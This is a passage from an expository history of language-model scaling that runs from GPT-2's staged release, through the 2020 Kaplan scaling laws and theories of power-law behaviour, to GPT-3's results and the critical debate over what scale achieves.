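- Cornell's readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small last step as a reason to go ahead.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.
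- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone.
- It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The lack of known misuse does not show whether the caution was justified. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably. In February it had found that GPT-2 usually needed a few attempts to produce a good passage, and that about half its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training data.

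### What newspapers told the public

The headlines were mostly about danger. In the *Independent*, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) described the software as too dangerous to make public, a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The BBC's headline was *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI* (Lee, 2019). *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) discussed GPT-2 in the context of Russian disinformation in the 2016 American election. A critic writing on Zeus News cited a *Guardian* headline about bracing for "the robot apocalypse" and asked why the story was news at all.

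Some of the press did notice the trend with size. Axios' *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (2019) reported that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, expected machine-written text to keep improving with more data and computing power. Vincent (2019), in *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, found GPT-2's flexibility more impressive than its fluency, and explained to readers of *The Verge* that most AI systems could do only one thing. He ended with David Luan, OpenAI's head of engineering, saying that the next step was simply to give the model more data. In November, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported that each larger model had been significantly better than the last, but attributed this to practice making perfect, which confuses a model's size with its training.

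The clearest statement came from Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whom Seabrook (2019) interviewed for *The Next Word*, a long *New Yorker* article. Sutskever said that with enough compute and data, GPT-2 would "do amazing things". He then compared the work to alchemy, which startled Seabrook and probably made the claim sound less scientific.

So attentive readers could learn that OpenAI expected bigger models to be better, but they would have had much more trouble finding out why. Vincent, Kahn, Cockburn, Axios, The Next Web and MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) gave no test scores for models of different sizes. This was partly because of OpenAI's announcement. Its table of records covered only the largest model, and a reader had to open the technical paper to find the other three. The announcement predicted in one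 sentence that ability would grow "with more compute and data", but spent several paragraphs on possible misuses and the reasons for withholding the model.

These are only a few articles, all in English, so they may not represent the wider coverage. They focused on the danger, and the effect of size appeared at most in a remark by someone at OpenAI, which a sceptical reader could reasonably dismiss as a company promoting its own work.

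### "The Bitter Lesson" and a reply

In March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published "The Bitter Lesson". The short essay became the best-known argument for relying on computation, though it did not mention language models.

Sutton argued from the history of AI that researchers usually begin by building what people know about a problem into their systems. This helps at first and is satisfying, but the gains run out, and a general method that can use far more computation overtakes it. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs built around human understanding of chess, and the same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features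 replaced systems that used features designed by researchers.

Sutton attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who plan for today's computers will want to add human knowledge to make up for their limits, but over a slightly longer period much more computation always becomes available. He thought two kinds of method, search and learning, could use any amount of it. He concluded that researchers should build in only the ability to discover things, not what people have already discovered.

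Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, answered within a week in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that the networks behind the success in image recognition contain human knowledge. Their designers built in the principle that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, because learning this would have taken the network far more computation. Human ingenuity had moved from designing features to designing the network. Brooks also objected that people can learn from a handful of examples where networks need enormous datasets, that chips were no longer improving at the old rate, and that only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs. He thought solutions should be judged by their total cost, including human effort.

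Sutton and Brooks disagree less about what happened than about how to classify it. Sutton counted the same image networks as a success for his side, since their designers had built in only a couple of general ideas about pictures. The disagreement that matters for scaling is about cost. Sutton's argument depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, which Brooks doubted. Brooks had a point, because the growth in computation that Amodei and Hernandez had measured since 2012 came mostly from laboratories buying more chips. But this does not vindicate building in human knowledge, because a general method can still overtake it when chips improve slowly, if laboratories are willing to pay for more of them.

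GPT-2 fits Sutton's argument fairly well. Nobody gave it rules of grammar or a dictionary, and the same model could do many different tasks to some degree. Brooks could have replied that people had chosen the pages it was trained on, designed the tokenizer and invented the Transformer.

Sutton now doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write, when they should learn from the results of their own actions. This view is consistent with his essay, because a model that depends on human writing depends on human knowledge. Patel later summarised the objection as the claim that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and computation, plus specially built practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet, though he cautioned that Sutton might put it differently.

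Amodei agreed with Patel that models see trillions of tokens and people do not. He called this a puzzle but guessed that it probably does not matter. He placed pretraining somewhere between a person's learning and the evolution that shaped the human brain, because a model, unlike a baby, starts from random numbers.

### Paying for more compute

Brooks's worry about who could afford the largest training runs applied to OpenAI as well. It had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In March 2019 it set up what it called a "capped-profit" company, a limited partnership that could take money from investors and pay them a limited return. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything beyond the cap was to go to the nonprofit, which stayed in control.

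OpenAI's stated reason was largely its need for compute. Seabrook reported that the company thought it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years to keep up with the growth in computation. It also wanted money to hire and keep researchers, so belief in scale was not its only motive. That belief also rested on work outside language. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned by playing the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of matches and beat the world's best human team that spring.

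In July Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, which had trained GPT-1 on eight GPUs. According to The New Yorker, the investment allowed OpenAI to build a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs.

Amodei said at the CFR event that he and his colleagues at OpenAI were measuring trends on language models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, about what an academic grant would cover, and forecasting that the trends would continue to $100 million and beyond. He thought that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the forecast, although many people inside and outside the company did not.

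Amodei was not certain either, and remembers the idea as "a 50/50 thing" in 2019. He told Patel that he claimed at the time only that success was much more likely than anyone thought. He now gives 90 per cent odds that within ten years AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". He did not say whether the earlier figure referred to the same outcome, and he was recalling it about seven years later. Even odds would have justified the spending if the payoff was as large as he believed, but a well-informed colleague could reasonably have looked at the same four GPT-2 models and bet the other way.

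## January 2020: the scaling laws are measured

The four GPT-2 models gave OpenAI four points on each curve, too few to determine its shape. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a much larger set of measurements. They varied the size of a Transformer, the amount of training text and the compute used, and found that loss followed a power law in each. Hestness and colleagues had reported similar curves in 2017, but for recurrent networks. OpenAI now had formulas for the design it was scaling up, including one for the loss it could expect from a given compute budget.

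### How the experiments worked

Kaplan and colleagues extended GPT-2's WebText with another ten months of links from Reddit. The new dataset, WebText2, had 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, of which they set aside 660 million for testing. A standard training run had 250,000 steps, each of which updated the model's parameters using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That comes to about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the dataset.

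To plot loss against size, they needed a single number for size. They left out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary, because it swamps the count in small models. In a network with 2 layers and vectors of length 128, the table has about 6.4 million parameters and everything else fewer than 400,000. Without the table, networks of different depths fell on a single line. The remaining number of parameters, $N$, is roughly

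$$N \approx 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$$

where the width is the length of each token's vector. The largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, comes out at about 1.47 billion.

The shape of the network mattered little. A network with only 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of the 48-layer GPT-2 design, which has roughly as many parameters. A single curve could describe all the models only because depth had so little effect. The team also trained LSTMs, which predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on the later ones.

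### The three laws

With $N$ for parameters, $D$ for tokens of training text and $C$ for compute in petaflop/s-days, the formulas are:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The large constant in each formula is the value at which the predicted loss would be 1 nat. It depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning. The exponent sets how quickly the loss falls. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula for $N$ gives a loss of about 2.30 nats, or a perplexity of about 10.

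Each law holds only while nothing else is holding the model back, so the conditions are part of the result:

| Quantity varied | Conditions | Range covered | Ten times as much lowers loss by | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The full dataset, with training continued almost until the loss stopped falling | about a millionfold | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Text | One model of about 700 million parameters, with training stopped once the test loss stopped falling | a few hundredfold | 20% | about 1,500 times |
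| Compute | More text than the model could use up, and the best model size for each budget | about a hundred-millionfold | 11% | about a million times |

The law for the amount of text has the least evidence. It comes from one model over a fairly narrow range, and the smallest portion of the dataset, about 22 million tokens, did not fit the pattern. One pass through that portion takes only about 40 parameter updates.

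The compute law includes a calculated correction for batch size. A training program processes a batch of text before each update to the model, and above a critical batch size, extra text improves the update little. Nearly all the runs used the same large batch, which wasted compute early in training. Kaplan and colleagues therefore measured the critical batch size separately and estimated how much compute each run would have needed without the waste. The exponent was 0.057 before the correction and 0.050 after it, and Kaplan and colleagues recommended the corrected law for predictions.

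They also combined the laws for parameters and text into one formula:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $N_c$ and $D_c$ are the two large constants, and $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ are the exponents for parameters and text. Fitting the combined formula changed their values slightly. If there is far more text than the model needs, the second term vanishes and only the model's size matters. If the model is enormous and the text limited, the first term vanishes and only the amount of text matters. In between, the formula gives how much text a larger model needs to keep learning rather than start memorising. A model 8 times larger needs about 5 times as much.

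### How to divide a compute budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a laboratory can train a large model briefly or a small one for a long time. A small model soon gets close to the lowest loss it can reach, and further training lowers the loss very little. A model that is too large uses up the compute before it has learned much.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. That meant a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model about 5 times larger on about twice as much text. They favoured size so strongly because larger models learned more from each token. The smallest model needed almost 100 times as much text as a very large one to reach the same loss.

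*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* advised stopping training while the loss was still about 10 per cent above where it would end up, whereas the normal practice was to continue until it had nearly stopped falling. Compared with stopping at 2 per cent, this required a model 2.7 times larger but used 65 per cent less compute to reach the same loss. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

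There was already some reason to doubt the advice that text should grow more slowly than the model. Kaplan and colleagues noted that Hestness and colleagues had found it should grow faster. The best model size was also hard to pin down, since a model anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times that size needed at most about 20 per cent more compute. In 2022 DeepMind researchers corrected the advice, finding that text should grow about as fast as the model.

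### What ten times the compute buys

The compute law has an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. To halve the loss, compute has to grow by a factor $k$ for which $k^{-0.05} = 0.5$. That gives $k = 2^{20}$, or about a million. Putting some budgets into the formula shows what this means in practice:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above | Perplexity |
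|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 | 5.4 |

The same figures can look like steady progress to an optimist and severe diminishing returns to a sceptic. Each row has a loss 11 per cent lower than the one above, and the points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. But going from 1 to 10 units takes 9 extra units and lowers the loss by 0.29, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 extra units and lowers it by only 0.20. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) describes the laws as useful because they make progress predictable despite diminishing returns, but predictable progress is not necessarily worth the resources it takes.

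At the pace that Amodei and Hernandez had measured for the largest training runs, a millionfold increase in compute would take under six years. If compute grew only as fast as chips usually improve, it would take about forty.

It also depends on how much a small fall in loss matters, which can't be worked out from the formula. Gwern's argument about bits per character implies that the last small gains come from the hardest material, so an 11 per cent fall may matter more than its size suggests.

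The millionfold figure has another weakness. All three formulas let the loss fall towards zero, which no model can reach on real text, so it makes more sense to measure how fast the avoidable part of the loss shrinks. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, refitted the data DeepMind published in 2022 with a minimum loss, or floor, included in the formula. They found that the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power of about one sixth. At that rate ten times the compute removes about 32 per cent of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes only 64 times the compute. Leaving the floor out of the formula can therefore make the returns look much worse. In small experiments, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that this omission could cut the estimated exponent by more than half. In 2020, however, nobody knew where the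 floor for language was, so nobody could say how much avoidable loss was left.

### Forecasting a model before training it

The formulas above describe one dataset and one tokenizer, so a laboratory with its own data has to fit its own line. Suppose it trains a model with 10 million parameters and gets a loss of 3.37, then one with 100 million and gets 2.83. The tenfold increase in size multiplied the loss by 0.84. If the trend holds, a model with a billion parameters should reach a loss of about 2.83 × 0.84 = 2.38. If all three models read the same amount of text, the two small runs together take about 11 per cent of the compute of the large one. A careful laboratory trains more than two small models, because two points can't show whether the trend is a line.

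OpenAI soon had a test of this, when it trained far larger models for GPT-3 later in 2020. The largest standard runs in the January paper took about 14 petaflop/s-days, by the paper's estimate. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gives the compute law fitted to the GPT-3 models, with an exponent of 0.048. At 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about 200 times the compute of the largest January runs, the January formula predicts a loss of 1.78 and the later fit gives 1.75. The match is close, although the two sets of models did not use exactly the same text or passage length.

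Before this, a company that spent ten times more on a model than anyone had before was gambling that it would be any better. With a fitted line, the company could predict the improvement, weigh it against the cost, and choose a model size to suit its budget. If a large run's loss drifted above the predicted curve, engineers had an early sign that something was broken and could stop before spending the rest of the money. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) describes scaling laws as guides for "derisking expensive training runs".

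The forecast still depends on researchers' choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed scaling studies and found that they differ in their equations, training setups and fitting methods, and that these differences can change the conclusions, including how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. Predicting the loss turned out to be easier than working out the best way to reach it. An investor could now know roughly what loss a given budget would buy, but still had to guess what anyone would pay for a model with that loss.

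### Images, video and mathematics

Kaplan and colleagues did not know which of their results came from the structure of language and which were more general. Henighan and colleagues, most of them also at OpenAI, tested this in October 2020 by training Transformers on about 100 million web images, about 100 hours of web video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems.

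The Transformer needed few changes, because all of these kinds of data can be turned into sequences of tokens. For small images, the model predicted the red, green and blue values of each pixel in turn. For mathematics, it took each problem as a sequence of characters, and only its predictions of the answer counted towards the loss.

In each case the loss fitted a power law plus a constant:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

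where $L_\infty$ is the floor, $C_0$ is a fitted constant and $\alpha$ is the exponent. The table leaves out the image and caption pairs, which gave similar results.

| Data | Floor (nats per token) | Exponent for compute | Best model size grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | none found | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
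| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Language has by far the smallest exponent, but the comparison is unfair because language is the only row without a floor. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of one, even with the largest GPT-3 models.

They interpreted the floor as the entropy of the data, meaning how unpredictable the data is even to a perfect model. The loss above the floor then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For the 8 × 8 images, the floor was about 602 nats per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it, so they were nearly perfect models of those images. Getting that close on larger images would need vastly more compute.

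The mathematics row shows that a fitted floor is not always entropy. The question fully determines the answer, so the answer has no entropy. These figures come from test problems harder than the ones in training, and the floor of 0.14 probably reflects the difficulty of going beyond familiar problems. Larger models did better on the harder problems only because they had reached a lower training loss, since models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well.

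Henighan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 32 × 32 image models to name the object in a picture. Error kept falling as a power law in model size, even at sizes where the loss on the images had almost reached its floor. The last bit of avoidable loss seems to have contained a lot of information about what the pictures showed. This was better evidence for the scaling hypothesis than a falling loss alone, although it came from one task on very small pictures.

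The researchers had not expected the best model size to follow nearly the same rule everywhere, growing as compute to the power of about 0.7. This agreement was weaker confirmation of the January advice than it seemed, because overlapping teams at the same company had used much the same method each time, and a flaw in it would have affected every result.

### Why a power law?

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory to explain the scaling laws, and called those for model size and compute "especially mysterious". Most explanations proposed since trace the power law either to patterns in the data or to the way neural networks learn.

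The earliest attempt after the paper involved geometry. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, supposed that a network reduces its data to a smaller number of independent features, $d$, and then has to approximate a smooth function of them. Imagine cutting the space of features into $N$ little cubes, about one for each parameter, and fitting a flat surface inside each one. The argument then goes:

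1. Each cube has a side of length $s = N^{-1/d}$.
2. A flat surface misses only the curvature of the function, so its error shrinks as $s^2$.
3. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it shrinks as $s^4$, which is $N^{-4/d}$.

The exponent is therefore $4/d$. Progress is slow when $d$ is large, because halving the side of the cubes takes $2^d$ times as many of them. The theory would also explain why changing the network's design hardly changes the slope, since the number of features depends mostly on the data. It worked well in artificial tests where Sharma and Kaplan controlled the number of features, but not for language. The measured exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 features, but their estimate for GPT-type models was at least 90, which would predict an exponent of about 0.044. Strictly, $4/d$ is only a lower limit on the exponent, so the result does not refute the theory, but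 it leaves the measured exponent unexplained.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same reasoning to the amount of data. With more examples, the gaps between them shrink, so a new case is likely to be closer to one the network has seen. They also identified a different regime, in which a model is already close to the best it could do with unlimited data or width. There the remaining loss falls with an exponent of 1, far faster than the loss of language models falls.

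Other researchers think that a network learns a long list of separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn the most frequently used skills first. Suppose the skill ranked $k$ is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, and that a model has room for the first $n$ skills. The remaining loss comes from all the rarer skills, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to $n^{-a}$. A power law in the frequency of skills thus produces a power law in the loss. Michaud and colleagues tried to sort a language model's behaviour into skills automatically, and tentatively found frequencies of roughly the right form. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which builds on this model, found that it predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training time. Brill (2024),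 in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, pointed out that theories of this kind assume a power law in the data and do not explain why such different kinds of data would all have one.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted a scaling exponent from measurable features of text. Words affect the words that follow them, but the effect weakens with distance. With little training text, random noise hides the weak long-range connections, so the model can use only nearby words. More text reduces the noise and lets the model use words further back. The researchers measured how quickly the connections weaken ($\beta$) and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more context ($\gamma$), and derived an exponent of $\gamma/(2\beta)$ for the amount of training text. It closely matched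 the slopes they observed in small models trained on Wikipedia articles and on simple machine-written stories. They state that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text. Their theory does not cover model size or compute, and they tested it only at small scale.

Others argue that power laws would appear even if the data contained none. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small Transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. They chose a network and walks with no power-law structure, but the loss still followed power laws in both model size and amount of data. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, suggested a possible mechanism. A language model has to represent many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts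 overlap and interfere with each other. The interference is inversely proportional to the model's width, largely regardless of how common each concept is. Building on this, Liu and Gore argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that better data or designs change only the multiplying constants.

Changing the data while keeping the model the same should help to decide between these views, because the exponent should change if it comes from the data. Barkeshli and colleagues did something like this by training on text from simpler and simpler artificial sources. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text got simpler, but the exponent for the amount of data stayed at about 0.5. Neither side predicted quite that, and the models had only two layers, so the result may not carry over to large ones. The question is still open, and without an accepted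 theory nobody can calculate in advance where a fitted line will bend.

### What the 2020 laws leave out

Kaplan and colleagues estimated roughly where their own trends must break. Under their advice, the amount of text grows so slowly with compute that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the text law allows. The two predictions meet at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a model of a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens of text and a loss of about 1.7. Those values could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way. At least one law had to fail by then, but it was impossible to tell from the laws alone which one. Kaplan and colleagues speculated that 1.7 might be close to the lowest possible loss for language, though they had seen no sign of the trends levelling off within the range they measured.

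The measured values also depend on the experimental setup. The models trained on one collection of web pages that Reddit users liked, mostly using one architecture and one training method. Their loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text fell with nearly the same exponent, so the trend was not limited to that collection. But the exponents that Henighan and colleagues measured differed widely between kinds of data, and the formulas do not predict how a new architecture would behave. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

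None of the formulas contains a term for what a model can do. They give a loss of 2.38 for a billion-parameter model, but not whether that model can add two numbers or translate a paragraph. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the average loss could hide sudden changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth gives no hint of which inventions are behind it. They left it to further research whether a falling loss would keep bringing better results on language tasks. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the claim about falling error can be tested, but that the claim about new abilities cannot, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. That seems too strong, since someone could refute the broader claim by training much larger models and finding that they were no better at anything people cared about.

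## 2020 and 2021: GPT-3 and a divided research field

In 2020 OpenAI tested the scaling hypothesis by training GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters. That was over 100 times as many as GPT-2 had, and ten times as many as any other model of its kind. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented the model on 28 May.

### Eight models and one body of text

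Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each, so the main difference between them was size. Training the largest took 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The team followed the January advice to use compute for larger models rather than more text. Its model with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much compute to train as Facebook's 2019 model RoBERTa-Large, which had only 355 million parameters but was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens.

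Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, the web archive that Radford and colleagues had found too messy for GPT-2. OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia or books, and kept mostly the pages that scored well. This filtering and the removal of duplicates reduced 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The team also sampled the text it considered higher quality more often. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the enlarged WebText nearly three times, but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

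Brown and colleagues extended the January trend to about a hundred times more compute and saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from it in the loss. The evidence at the top of the curve is thin, though, because there is no model between GPT-3 and the second-largest, which had 13 billion parameters and took 268 petaflop/s-days to train.

### What came with the lower loss

Brown and colleagues used few-shot prompting instead of fine-tuning, usually with 10 to 100 solved examples in the input. They also tried one example and none. Average scores over 42 tests rose with model size in all three cases, and fastest in the few-shot case.

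GPT-3 made large gains on some tests. It answered 29.9 per cent of one set of factual questions, up from GPT-2's 4.1 per cent. On LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, GPT-2 had scored 63.2 per cent. GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent, or 86.4 per cent with examples in its prompt. Weeks earlier, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had cited LAMBADA as a sign of diminishing returns, because going from 8 to 17 billion parameters had added only 1.5 points. They argued that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward".

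The sharpest jump between model sizes was in arithmetic. Given 50 solved sums, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 per cent of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and roughly a tenth of five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model got only half of the two-digit sums right, and less than 10 per cent of anything harder. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes also suggested this, since it often failed to carry a 1.

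The researchers also tested whether people could recognise machine-written news. They had each model write articles of about 200 words for 25 headlines from a news site. Around 80 Americans per model then judged whether each article came from a person or a machine. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and readers were right 86 per cent of the time when the model was deliberately bad.

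| Parameters | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 76% |
| 350 million | 7.4 | 61% |
| 760 million | 16 | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 28 | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 55 | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 139 | 60% |
| 13 billion | 268 | 55% |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 52% |

GPT-3 was much weaker at comparing two pieces of text. On a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing. On SuperGLUE, a collection of harder language tests, it scored 71.8, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT-Large at 69.0 and far below the best fine-tuned system at 89.0. A bug had also left some test material in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that did not overlap with the training text, and most results barely changed.

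"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, argued that size alone was unlikely to be enough, because training treats every token as equally important and a model that has only read text knows little about the physical world. It said that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and proposed adding human judgements, reinforcement learning and images, all of which laboratories later used.

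### Gwern's case for scaling

Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response to GPT-3. An obvious reply to its central argument, that a low enough loss requires something like understanding, is that a big enough model could just memorise more. Gwern's answer, with addition as the example, goes like this:

1. A table of remembered sums takes up less of a network than a general procedure for adding, so a small model with little data will memorise.
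2. The web contains far more sums than any table could hold, and every missing sum costs the model some loss.
3. With enough data, the procedure becomes the cheaper way to predict, and training favours it.

GPT-3's arithmetic only partly fits this account, because it got about nine in ten five-digit additions wrong, and a model that had fully learned to add would not. Gwern blamed the tokenizer, which splits long numbers into awkward pieces, and noted that writing the numbers with commas helped considerably.

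Gwern had never found the general argument convincing by itself. It felt "too much like a magic trick", because computer science has plenty of methods that solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Results from models of up to 17 billion parameters had also suggested to Gwern that the curves were starting to bend. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it was ten times larger and the curves had not bent. The essay therefore depends more on one experiment than on its theory, and Gwern admits in it that nobody could say which abilities would come next.

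Gwern confused bits with nats, which made the essay's case look weaker than it was. Gwern asks what another fall of about 30 per cent in the loss would bring, if a fall of 50 per cent had produced GPT-3. The real fall was only about 25 per cent, so the next step, which Gwern forecast for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, would be slightly larger than the one that produced GPT-3.

### Did size add anything new?

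nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked in language processing and admired GPT-2, called the GPT-3 paper disappointing within days. GPT-2 had already shown that bigger Transformers do surprising things, and this was the same point with a bigger number. The talk of learning from examples also looked doubtful. A model that knows how to add should not need 50 sums to get going, so what could the fiftieth tell it? On many individual tests the scores had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, even though the loss was still falling smoothly. nostalgebraist expected people to go on preferring fine-tuning for practical work.

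A year later the same writer, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, developed this into a theory of what scale does. Larger models mostly "de-noise" abilities that small ones already have, making them more reliable and easier to bring out. There were several pieces of evidence:

- **BERT-Large** is about 500 times smaller than GPT-3 and roughly matched it on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning. The ability was already there at that size.
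- **Translation.** Another pseudonymous researcher, janus, found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it had often not attempted a translation at all. The examples were telling it what to do, not teaching it French.
- **Presidents.** Henighan and colleagues had reported that models with 100 million parameters think every American president is George Washington. nost gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates, and even when a small model's first guess was wrong, the right name was often among its top ten.

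nost also had an explanation. Because loss is a logarithm, raising the probability of a correct token from 1 to 2 per cent counts for as much as raising it from 50 to 100 per cent. Training therefore rewards a model for repairing its worst weaknesses first, and it becomes passable at everything long before it is excellent at anything. In nost's experience GPT-3 still broke down as badly as the small models, only less often. In one sample Dumbledore dies, turns up alive in hospital, and the text then becomes a cheerful film review. An average like the 52 per cent in the news test hides failures of this kind.

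This was the best technical criticism of GPT-3, and parts of it have held up. Prompting does underestimate what a model can do, and later models rarely need dozens of examples to identify the task a user wants done. But nost had to add a correction before publishing, because early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed some abilities improving sharply at around 100 billion parameters, much as arithmetic had. The forecasts were less accurate. Most people now use language models by typing a request, not by fine-tuning them. nost also expected larger models to stay weak at abstract reasoning, but they became very good at mathematics and programming. That took reinforcement learning as well as scale, so nost could still be partly right about scale alone.

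### Parrots, octopuses and common sense

Others thought that better test scores were beside the point. In July 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about a hyperintelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. But it has never seen the land, so when the other person describes a new emergency and asks for help, it has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025), for its oral history *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*, that they wrote the paper to end an argument on Twitter but did not succeed.

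In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model learns how words go together but not how the world works, so training on more text would make it more fluent but not trustworthy. In one of their tests, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, had already acknowledged that it struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

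Later models answer such questions easily, so the stronger claim, that text and scale could not supply this kind of common sense, now looks wrong. The octopus argument is harder to settle. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small Transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. A system trained only on sequences can therefore build some model of what produced them. Bender and Koller could reply that this still isn't meaning as they define it, and test scores can't settle that disagreement.

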